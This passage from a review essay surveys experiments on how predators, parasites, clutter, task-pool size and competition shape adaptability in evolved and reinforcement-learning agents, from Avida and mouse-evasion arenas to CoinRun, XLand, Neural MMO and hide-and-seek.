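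The prey also improved in ways that the measure of sensory decisions did not capture. Predators from the middle of a run made about a third fewer successful attacks on prey from the end of the run than on prey from the beginning. This improvement continued through long periods when the use of sensory information barely changed. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase, because prey kept finding new ways to escape that were no more complicated than the old ones.

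### Parasites and harder ways to feed

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) replaced the predators with parasites. Their world had room for 14,400 hosts and was well mixed, so an organism's position made no difference.

A host obtained its resources by performing at least one of nine logical functions on binary numbers. One of the simplest, NOT, turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they match. The genome could contain only one kind of logical instruction, NAND, so the organisms had to build every other function from it. NOT takes one NAND instruction, while EQU takes at least five, in a program of nearly 20 instructions that must all work together. The harder functions earned no more resources than the easy ones.

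A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed at least one function in common. The parasite then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host that fed by performing NOT could therefore switch to another function to escape parasites that performed only NOT.

After 500,000 updates, EQU had evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. In an earlier Avida experiment, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, but organisms received larger rewards for harder functions. The success rate with parasites was fairly similar, even though no one had designed a series of rewards.

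An ordinary arms race, in which each side needs ever stronger weapons or defences, cannot fully explain this result. EQU gives no special protection, because a parasite that performs EQU can infect an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite can infect a NOT host. Hosts could in principle have alternated between two easy functions forever, but the parasites became generalists. They often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, so a host that returned to an old function was likely to meet parasites that could still exploit it. Hosts were safer with a function the parasites had not yet acquired, and soon only the harder functions were left.

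Another set of runs supports this explanation. When hosts started with EQU, their complexity fell quickly because easier functions let them escape parasites that also started with EQU. It then levelled off at about the same level as in runs that started with NOT. Parasites created selection for hosts that performed different functions, and hosts became more complex only because most of the remaining functions were hard to perform.

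A host can be complex in this sense without having general ability, since one that performs only EQU does just one difficult thing. The rules even discouraged versatility, because a host that performed several functions was open to more kinds of parasite.

As a closer measure of adaptability, Zaman and colleagues took the most common genome from each population, tried every possible change to a single instruction, and counted the changes that switched the host from one function to another. Such changes were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The difference was smaller, but still present, between hosts that performed identical functions. The populations had become quicker to adapt over generations, but no host learned during its life. The team did not expose the hosts to a new kind of threat, so the extra adaptability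 may be specific to parasites.

### Fixed, changing and adapting threats

Zaman and colleagues ran four more treatments to test whether hosts became more complex because the parasites adapted to them, or simply because the parasites were numerous and varied or kept changing.

The cured treatment removed all the parasites halfway through each run. The hosts ended up much less complex than those that still had parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any. Some of the gain therefore lasted for the rest of the run, but much of it depended on continued danger, which evolution needed to keep complex functions as well as to discover them.

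In the frozen treatment, hosts evolved against a varied set of parasites taken from the middle of an earlier run, and the researchers kept the mix of parasite genomes constant. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve. Varied and difficult enemies are therefore not enough to produce the full effect.

In the replayed treatment, the researchers tested whether change in the parasites was enough to produce the full effect. They took parasite genomes saved every 1,000 updates in earlier runs and released them in the same order against new hosts. The parasites changed over time, but not in response to the hosts they were infecting. The hosts again gained some complexity but fell well short of the full effect, so change alone does not explain it.

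The challenge treatment kept hosts and parasites adapting to each other but removed their populations. The researchers searched for one mutant host that could resist the current parasite, then for one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The hosts became no more complex than those without parasites. Parasites that respond to each new defence are therefore also not enough to make hosts more complex if they can lose the ability to exploit old defences.

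The table uses the test statistics in the paper to compare the sizes of these effects. It shows the approximate chance that a random population from one treatment is more complex than a random population from another, counting ties as half, so 50% means no difference.

| Parasites | Chance that hosts are more complex than hosts without parasites | Chance that hosts are less complex than hosts with coevolving parasites |
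|---|---|---|
| Coevolving throughout | 92% | – |
| Removed halfway (cured) | 68% | 78% |
| Fixed mix (frozen) | 68% | 78% |
| Changing on a schedule (replayed) | 61% | 76% |
| One at a time (challenge) | about 50% | 85% |

The replayed parasites died out in 30 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of the original runs, so many hosts spent part of the experiment without parasites. This could be one reason those hosts gained so little complexity. But the frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs, and their hosts also fell well short in complexity, so extinction cannot fully explain the difference.

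These results suggest that a simulated world should have predators that learn, rather than predators that are only varied or that change on a schedule. They also suggest keeping some older predators in the world. A wolf may learn to counter an agent's latest trick but forget how to counter the one before, which lets the agent survive by alternating between the two. The agent has to find a new trick if the pack as a whole can counter every trick so far.

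Coevolving parasites also kept more lineages of hosts alive. Without parasites, the most recent common ancestor of the final hosts typically lived 70% of the way through the run, so one lineage had replaced all the others. With parasites, it typically lived only 3% of the way through. Bejjani and colleagues suspected that large worlds help evolution by preserving a variety of policies. Zaman's parasites preserved variety in a world with no spatial structure, so an adapting threat might provide some of the same benefit as a larger map.

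### Layouts that reward planning

Planning may help prey in a dangerous world only if the layout gives them several ways to escape. Mugan and MacIver tested this in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020) by comparing two ways of choosing actions in a simulated chase. Their simulations can show where planning is useful, but not whether it would evolve there, because nothing evolved in them.

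The chase took place on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prey had to reach a safe cell on the far side, at least 14 moves away. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey on 75% of its moves and moved at random on the rest.

A prey that planned could simulate up to 5,000 future states before each move, using a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. A prey that relied on habit chose a complete route that had worked for a planner and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

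Mugan and MacIver measured clutter as entropy. If p is the share of cells that contain an obstacle, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 for an empty map and 1 when obstacles fill half the cells. The table converts the three ranges they compared into numbers of obstacles.

| Clutter (entropy) | Share of cells blocked | Obstacles on the map | Which strategy survived more often |
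|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0–0.3) | 0–5% | 0–12 | No clear difference |
| Middle (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | 18–33 | Planning |
| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | 43–71 | No clear difference |

Successful prey nearly always followed the walls on open maps, and crowded maps had only one or two usable routes, so a memorised route worked about as well as planning on both kinds of map. Maps with a moderate number of obstacles had open areas next to sheltered ones, and the best route depended on where the predator was. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles or lured the predator out of the way. MacIver explained in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) that "your movement can hide or reveal your presence to an adversary."

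The overall advantage of planning was moderate. Mugan and MacIver also grouped the maps by the natural habitat they resembled, and 139 resembled land. If one picks a result at random for each strategy from the land group, planning has the higher survival rate about 72% of the time, judging by their test statistic. On maps that resembled sparse seagrass or coral reefs, the difference was not statistically clear.

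These results may explain why barriers made no difference to the prey that Wagner and colleagues studied. Barriers covering 1.5% of a map give an entropy of only about 0.1, well inside the range where planning did not help. More obstacles might have had an effect, especially if they also blocked the view.

Planning also required good eyesight. On the maps with the most varied escape routes, the researchers limited some prey to seeing one, three or five cells ahead. These prey could plan, but they survived no more often than prey that relied on habit and could see the whole unobstructed map. The short-sighted prey often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes.

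Even on the maps that rewarded planning, prey did not need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver (2019), in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, let prey follow habit in enclosed areas and plan when they moved into the open. These prey relied on habit 75% to 85% of the time, and their survival rate was only 9% lower than when they planned constantly. Enlarging a map might therefore do little to encourage planning if it mostly adds places where habit is good enough.

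The comparison probably exaggerates the need for planning. The prey that relied on habit ignored the predator once they had chosen a route, whereas an ordinary trained policy can react to the predator at every step without planning. Some of planning's advantage must come from reacting to the predator, and the experiment does not show how much. The predator also neither planned nor learned, so it was the kind of fixed danger that Zaman and colleagues found less effective than an adapting one.

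All the maps were the same size, so the differences came from layout alone. Mugan and MacIver did not test larger maps because planning on them would have taken too much computation. Enlarging the maps from 15 by 15 cells to 20 by 20 would have raised the number of possible states from about 10³⁶ to 10⁵². It is still an open question whether the best amount of clutter changes with world size.

Live mice behave in some of the same ways. *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) describes an arena 2.34 metres wide in which a robot chased mice and fired puffs of air. With both obstacles and the robot present, the mice took more varied routes and paused more often. They also peeked around obstacles and seemed to lure the robot away from their goal.

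*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) reports that two mice in the same kind of arena avoided the robot in 86% of 230 runs. A simulated mouse using a standard planning method had to examine about 175,000 possible branches before each move to do as well. It needed only about 100 when it considered only routes between places where open and sheltered areas met. The amount of computation an agent needs in a dangerous world can therefore depend heavily on whether it knows where planning is worthwhile.

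Agents can also survive about as often as animals while behaving very differently. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the arena. The agents succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 86% for mice. But they visited only 21% of the arena and usually went straight for the goal, while the mice visited 77% of it, kept close to walls and often waited before setting out. An agent that explores so little of its surroundings might do badly if the predator or the goal changed, although this comparison did not test that.

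### Mixed evidence from animals

Guppies from Trinidad provide some evidence that predators favour larger brains. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that females bred for large brains did better at a learning task than females bred for small ones, though the paper is a reply to critics who disputed what this result showed. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues then put large- and small-brained guppies in six artificial streams with a natural predator (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). Over five months, survival was 13.5% higher among large-brained females than small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to the males' survival.

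Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, studied guppies whose ancestors had been moved from a river with many predators to four safer streams eight or nine years earlier. They found no clear sign of the shrinkage in brain size that might be expected if predators favour larger brains. Relative to body size, brains in two of the streams were about 12% heavier than in the original population. Brains were 6.3% heavier in the third stream and 1.9% lighter in the fourth, but neither difference was statistically clear.

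The safer streams also had denser guppy populations and different food supplies, so the change may have had little to do with predators. Earlier comparisons of wild fish had variously linked more predation to larger brains, to smaller brains, or to neither. Brain size is also only an indirect sign of how well an animal handles new situations.

The evidence from birds that live through harsh winters is also mixed. Mountain chickadees hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and rely on memory to find them. According to *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*, their spatial memory is strongly heritable and predicts how long they live, particularly at high elevations. This suggests that a harsh environment can select for better memory when survival depends directly on it.

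Great tits do not hide food in this way. *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting* tested how well birds from high and low elevations remembered which of three trees held food. The harshness of their surroundings did not explain the differences in memory. The birds with the most accurate memories also found it harder to adjust when the researchers moved the food, so accurate memory that helps in a stable world can be a handicap when the world changes.

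*Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) describes the food-hiding species in this family of birds as specialists in spatial memory. The great tit is a generalist that is especially innovative and good at learning by watching others. Both kinds of bird have to survive the winter, so whether a harsh season favours general ability may depend on whether one specialised skill is enough to get through it.

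## Reinforcement-learning experiments on the number and richness of worlds

In most of the evolution experiments, a population spent its whole history on a single map. Reinforcement-learning researchers can easily give an agent a different map in every episode, so they can measure how many worlds it needs to train on before it can handle one it has never seen. Their experiments usually place one agent in a world of fixed size, so they are poor evidence about area or population. They are the best available evidence about the task pool, and they provide some evidence about richness.

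### Levels in CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of how many training levels an agent needs to play well on new ones. It used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end, and dies if it touches an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could create as many as they wanted and keep some out of training.

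Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and were then tested on new levels with no further practice. Every agent had 256 million steps of experience. That was enough to play about 2 million levels once each, so an agent with 100 levels played each of them roughly 20,000 times. The rules, the dangers and the amount of experience stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the number of levels. The table gives the share of levels that agents completed, for a small network and a deeper one.

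| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to narrow the gap between its success rates on training and new levels to two percentage points, and the small network needed about 16,000. Both generalized far better than the worst-case bound described earlier can guarantee. For a network with a million weights, that bound requires hundreds of millions of levels to guarantee a gap below ten points, but the deeper network achieved this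 with 2,000.

Better training methods can partly make up for having fewer training levels. With 500 training levels, standard regularisation improved scores on new levels, and making the agents act at random some of the time improved them more. Randomness may have helped because a memorised sequence of moves fails as soon as a random action throws the agent off it.

The number of levels needed varied widely between games. In RandomMazes, the agent searches for a goal in mazes of 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells and sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Nothing in the maze can hurt it. Agents trained on 4,000 mazes solved 93% of those but only 78% of new ones, and the gap shrank to one point only with 64,000 training mazes. This harmless game thus needed about 16 times as many levels as one full of lethal obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it needed more because the agent has to remember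 where it has been. The danger in a world is therefore a poor guide to how many versions of it an agent must see.

CoinRun-Platforms is a harder game with larger levels, several coins and moving monsters. The agents' average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Scores on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. The agents may have been able to memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, which would explain the initial fall. The researchers attributed the later rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acted as an unplanned curriculum.

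*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on Procgen's 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 levels of each. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on every level. In many games, the training score again improved as the training set grew.

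In eight of the games, the researchers also trained an agent on only one difficult level. After 200 million steps, the agents had earned no reward. A varied set includes easier levels, where an agent can earn its first rewards by chance, so adding worlds can make the hard ones learnable as well as prevent memorisation.

In another test, agents played the levels in a fixed order and went back to the first one whenever they failed. They became competent at the early levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. A huge map on which every life begins in the same place could cause the same problem, because the agent would see the land around its starting point thousands of times and rarely see the rest.

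Later researchers mostly stopped asking how many levels were enough and used Procgen to compare algorithms. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that did this. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the usual training set of 200 levels. That number is a convention that makes the test demanding, and nobody proposed it as the number of worlds an agent needs.

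### Tasks with hidden rules

CoinRun's levels differ in layout but share the same rules, so a fixed policy can master all of them. The agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* has to discover some of the rules. It acts in XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional simulation that it sees through a first-person camera.

An XLand task combines a world with a game. The world consists of the terrain, the objects on it and the starting positions. The game consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules, which replace some objects with others when a condition holds. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The first version of XLand had no production rules.

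To make a task, the generating program picks a goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to the objects the goal requires. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that use up something the agent needs. Finally, it hides some of the information. It may show the agent only that a rule exists, or which objects the rule involves but not what to do with them.

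Objects in XLand come in four shapes and three colours, and the conditions use a handful of relations, such as touching, holding and seeing. Combining these in different ways produces an enormous number of possible tasks. Because the tasks all draw on the same few elements, XLand is only moderately rich, and the number of tasks exaggerates how varied the agent's experience is.

Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next. A training episode has one to six trials, and rewards from every trial count, so training favours weights that make the agent remember what it finds out and use it later. In one test task, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Combining the right pair of objects creates the cube, and combining the wrong pair destroys the ingredients. In an example run, the agent reached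 a dead end in the first trial and scored 0. It scored 13 in the second and 16 in the third, after finding a better route.

A dead end counts as a hazard here because the agent cannot undo it, but the setback lasts at most 40 seconds. Nothing in XLand kills the agent, and a failed experiment wastes only part of one trial. These conditions are unusually safe for learning, so the results may not hold in a world where eating a poisonous berry can kill the agent permanently.

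The Adaptive Agents Team tested the agent on 1,000 tasks whose terrain and combinations of goals and rules had not appeared in training. A score of 1 meant doing as well as a copy of the agent trained further on the test tasks. The agent scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks in the first trial and on 72% by the thirteenth. Between those trials, the score it exceeded on four fifths of the tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. On 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players did.

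The agent's type of memory mattered as much as its tasks. In XLand, networks that could retrieve stored moments from earlier trials learned to adapt, but an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its past inputs into one fixed-size summary, did not.

### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

The team compared two curricula with random task selection. In one, called no-op filtering, the agent and a dummy policy that never acts each attempt a candidate task ten times before the agent trains on it. The filter rejects the task if the agent already keeps the goal satisfied at least 40% of the time in more than five attempts. It also rejects tasks where the agent's results hardly vary or are no different from the dummy's, which suggests that the agent cannot yet influence the outcome.

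The other curriculum, prioritised level replay, looks for tasks on which the agent misjudges how much reward is coming. If V is the agent's estimate of future reward now, V′ its estimate one step later, r the reward in between and γ the discount factor, then the error at that step is

|r + γV′ − V|.

The program keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest average errors, and the agent trains only on these. Four times out of five, the program draws a new task from the pool only to check whether its error is large enough for the archive. It measures errors only in the last trial, because an agent that is still exploring a task is expected to make prediction errors. Once the agent can predict a task well, tasks with larger errors replace it in the archive.

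Agents trained with either curriculum scored much higher than those trained on randomly chosen tasks, on the first trial as well as later ones. Prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials. Both methods selected more complicated tasks as training went on, such as tasks with more rules, although neither measures complexity. The agent had access to 25 billion tasks but in effect trained on a changing list of 1,000.

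### A pool of 200 million tasks and one of 25 billion

The team tested the effect of task pool size by training otherwise identical agents on a small pool and a large one. The runs used no-op filtering and lasted 25 billion steps. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates that assume 30 trials of about 190 steps for each selected task.

| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
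| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tasks (worlds × games) | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Average times training used each world | about 1,100 | about 90 |
| Average times training used each game | about 90 | about 9 |

The large pool gave higher scores on new tasks, at both the median and the 20th percentile, for both of the network sizes the team tried, which had 23 million and 75 million weights in their main part. The improvement was greater at the 20th percentile, so the extra tasks helped most where the agent was weakest. The larger network also improved more, and the team suggested that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

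The totals of 200 million and 25 billion tasks are misleading, because no agent came close to trying every task in either pool. Even if every trial had been as short as XLand allows, 25 billion steps would have covered only about 11 million tasks. If the agents trained on the small pool memorised anything, it was probably particular worlds and games, which recurred in new combinations. On this reading, the useful change was having about ten times as many worlds and about ten times as many games, which multiply to give the 125-fold increase in tasks.

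The experiment increased worlds and games together, so it cannot show which helped. More worlds would mainly teach the agent to find its way around, and more games to work out rules. Each agent also came from a single training run, although the team had seen little variation between random seeds elsewhere. For the first 4 billion steps, all the agents learned partly by imitating a teacher trained on the small pool, which may have reduced the difference between them.

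### Terrain and the size of the network

The same team ran a test that comes closer to varying richness. The team moved every task from the varied terrain to one empty room, keeping the same kinds of objects, goals and rules. To keep the number of tasks similar, it replaced the 4,000 worlds with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects. It then trained networks of different sizes in the empty room and in the varied terrain.

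In the empty room, scores rose with network size up to about 42 million weights and then fell. In the varied terrain, scores were still rising at 75 million, the largest size in the comparison. Both settings had about the same number of tasks, so the simple world apparently limited what a larger network could gain. This result fits the argument that a world is big or small only in relation to the agent.

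The comparison has two weaknesses. The agents in the empty room learned from a different teacher, the last in a line of more than six generations that began in the older version of XLand, and the team acknowledged that it could not separate the teacher's influence from the terrain's. The team also tested each group only in the kind of world it had trained in. The experiment therefore shows that larger networks helped in the richer world, but not that training among cliffs and ramps makes an agent better at anything in an empty room.

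### From memorising tasks to learning them

Simpler experiments show more clearly why the number of tasks matters. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made their tasks from a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose one way to scramble all the images and shuffled which label went with which digit. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

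With few training tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, so it improved during familiar tasks but not during new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks, it learned new tasks from the examples alone. After 99 examples of a new scrambling, it labelled 74% of digits correctly. It also labelled 62% of clothing pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had seen no clothing in training.

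Large networks were also necessary, but the amount of information a network could carry from one example to the next predicted success better than the number of weights did. This is consistent with the recurrent network's failure in XLand.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem for which the best possible answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network is given examples, each pairing another list, x, with a result, y. To produce y, each number in x is multiplied by the matching number in w, and the products are added together with some noise. After at most 15 examples, the network must predict y for a new x.

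One good strategy is to compare the examples with the training tasks. The prediction comes from a weighted average of the known lists, in which task i has a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i would make on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No strategy does better on the training tasks. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates w from the examples alone:

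ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X and y contain all the examples so far, and I is the identity matrix. No strategy does better when w can be any list from the distribution that produced the training tasks.

The difference is easiest to see when each task is defined by one number, w, instead of eight. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, and a new task has w = 5. The first example is x = 1, y = 5. The comparing strategy favours w = 3 almost entirely, and it will still predict 3 after a thousand examples. Ridge regression estimates w as 5/1.25, or 4, after one example and as 20/4.25, or about 4.7, after four such examples. In the world of poisonous berries, the comparing strategy is like recognising an old map and recalling which colour was poisonous there, while ridge regression is like tasting a berry to find out.

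Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks followed the comparing strategy. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions on new tasks gradually approached those of ridge regression. The effect of further training, however, changed abruptly at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With somewhat fewer than 16,384 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the network towards comparing and away from ridge regression. With more than 32,768, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though this made the network slightly worse on the training tasks than it could have been. The change around the threshold should become steeper with longer training.

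The threshold depends on the network, the training method and the task. Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for a smaller network, which fits the idea that a network with less room to memorise stops memorising at fewer tasks. A regularisation technique called weight decay also lowered the threshold, but reduced accuracy somewhat. When the hidden lists grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, a modest increase given that the variety of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. If richer worlds behaved in the same way, they would require more training tasks, but far fewer than one for every combination.

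These figures should not be applied to simulated worlds, because the networks only made predictions. They did not have to find their own examples, as an agent in a world with hidden rules does, and a wrong answer never stopped the supply of examples. The new lists also came from the same distribution as the old ones. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) moves towards more realistic material by training a transformer on several smaller datasets from different domains, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model trained on one huge collection was already trained on the test data.

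The direction of the effect may be more useful to a designer than the threshold's exact value. Below the threshold, extra training on the same tasks made networks worse at new ones, and above it, extra training made them better. A designer could train an agent for longer on a fixed pool of tasks and watch its score on held-out tasks. If that score falls while the training score rises, the pool is probably too small for that agent.

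### When a larger pool is not the remedy

More tasks can also slow learning. Kirsch and colleagues found that their networks often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps before suddenly improving, and that this plateau lasted longer when there were more tasks. With small batches of experience and a very large pool of tasks, some networks were still stuck when training ended. The researchers removed the plateau by using the same arrangement of labels for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first, and general learning followed. The general solution was always better, but without this help training reached it late or not at all, which is broadly consistent with Ngo's hard paths hypothesis.

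XLand agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks and Procgen agents that trained on a single hard level both had too few tasks at the right difficulty to learn from. Enlarging the pool of tasks helps only if it happens to add easier ones. When an agent does badly even on its training tasks, choosing better among them is more promising than adding more. When it does well on its training tasks but badly on new ones of the same kind, as in CoinRun with 100 levels, it needs more worlds or a method that discourages memorising.

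Neither change gives the agent experiences that the generator hardly ever produces. One of the hand-designed XLand tasks requires the agent to bring two objects together, but both vanish if it touches them. Human players solved it by pushing with a third object. The Adaptive Agent failed, and the Adaptive Agents Team noted that XLand extremely rarely requires using one object to move another. Another 25 billion tasks from the same program would include such situations at about the same low rate. The designer would have to change what the worlds contain, or at least how often these situations appear.

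Researchers outside the largest laboratories can now study these choices with less computing power. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, rebuilt XLand's system of goals and rules in a two-dimensional grid and published sets of millions of tasks. Their baseline agents trained at millions of steps per second, but the tasks were still challenging for them. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), most earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning used either very simple tasks or small collections of hard ones, because training on many different tasks took so much computation. *Kinetix* (2024) trains agents on open-ended, physics-based control tasks, which can vary in how bodies move and collide as well as in a list of rules.

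A fast grid world would make it practical to test the effects of the number of worlds and the number of games separately. The Adaptive Agents Team compared only a pool with few worlds and few games with one that had many of both. Two more pools, one with 4,000 worlds and 500,000 games and the other with 50,000 of each, would show which increase had helped. At a million steps per second, a run of 25 billion steps takes about seven hours, whereas the team needed about a week to train a teacher for that many steps in XLand. Researchers could therefore repeat all four conditions with many random seeds.

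## Reinforcement-learning experiments on danger, scarcity and competition

Nothing in XLand can kill an agent, and CoinRun's obstacles are equally deadly however many levels the agent trains on, so those experiments test the effect of more training worlds but not of danger. Other researchers have trained agents in worlds with hunger, predators and rivals. Their results are harder to interpret because a more dangerous world usually also has less food for each agent, a harder task or a different reward.

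### Larger populations in Neural MMO

Neural MMO, the survival world of Suarez and colleagues, imitates online role-playing games in which many players share a map. Each agent starts at the edge of the map with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water at every step. The agent loses one point of health per step when either runs out and two when both do. An agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps.

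Water is unlimited, but food is not. A food tile provides five units and then has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step, so it grows back after 40 steps on average. One agent therefore needs at least eight food tiles to survive indefinitely, and 128 agents need more than 1,000. A lone agent survives easily, but an agent in a crowd has to find food that the others have not already eaten.

Agents can also fight. A blow at close range kills outright, while attacks from further away do less damage or briefly freeze the target. Every point of damage transfers a unit of food and a unit of water to the attacker. The researchers can switch combat off, and agents can live mainly by foraging when it is on.

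Suarez and colleagues trained agents with population caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then ran tournaments that merged agents from two experiments into one world. Agents from the larger population always won, even when the merged world held about as many agents as the smaller population had trained with, so their advantage did not come only from being used to crowds.

Other conditions changed along with population size. Up to 16 agents shared each policy, so raising the population cap from 16 to 128 also raised the number of separate policies from one to eight. With the higher cap, an agent met seven other policies that were also learning, instead of only copies of itself. The food available per agent fell as the population grew. The researchers also gave each of an experiment's 100 worlds its own cap, chosen at random up to the maximum, so agents in the larger experiments trained with a wider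 range of population sizes. Any of these differences could have made their policies more robust. But with more policies, each learned from smaller batches of experience, which usually makes training less stable.

In further experiments on a single fixed map, the researchers varied the number of agents and the number of policies separately. More agents covered more of the map, because they spread out to avoid competition. More policies led to more specialisation, with each policy keeping to its own region. One policy tended to produce one long path into the map, whereas eight produced many shorter ones. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) reported in *Neural MMO v1.3* that this effect had levelled off by 32 policies.

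When the maps varied, agents explored well at every population size, so crowding clearly improved exploration only where the map never changed. Agents from larger populations still won the tournaments on varied maps, so they must have learned something besides how to explore.

Suarez and colleagues called competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and pointed out that jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. For example, if the best way to beat a rival is to reach the nearest berry first, adding rivals will produce faster runners and little else.

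The 2020 version of Neural MMO includes a map that links danger to reward. Agents start in a safe central area with little food. There is more food further out, but stronger agents can attack there, so an agent could choose how much danger to face. The researchers trained their agents on a different map, so they did not test whether this design helps.

Two contests in 2022 were closer to held-out tests, because agents faced opponents they had not met in training. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that the best entries in the first succeeded with mostly standard reinforcement learning and some engineering specific to the game. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder successor in which 128 agents in 16 teams had survival as their only goal, with a trading system and a ring of harmful fog that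 closed in. Only three entrants beat the stronger built-in opponents every time, compared with nine in the earlier contest, and nobody did well until the organisers published a working example. The extra rules and dangers made the game harder to learn, but the contest did not test whether mastering them made an agent better at anything else.

### Walls, boxes and ramps

Hide-and-seek shows the effect of rivals that adapt more clearly, because it has no hunger or death. Baker and colleagues did not reward agents for touching the boxes or ramps, but hiders and seekers still went through six stages as they responded to each other: chasing, building shelters, using ramps, locking ramps, riding boxes and locking boxes. Seekers took about 100 million episodes to start using ramps, and hiders began locking the ramps away about 10 million episodes later. Seekers began riding boxes only after 380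 million episodes, when they discovered they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp.

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. But agents then learned to ride boxes, which was possible only because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The researchers doubt that the game has any further stages in its current form. If they are right, the arms race ended because the simulated world left no new strategies to discover, even though both sides could still learn.

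They also tried making the world less varied, with the following results.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
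| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

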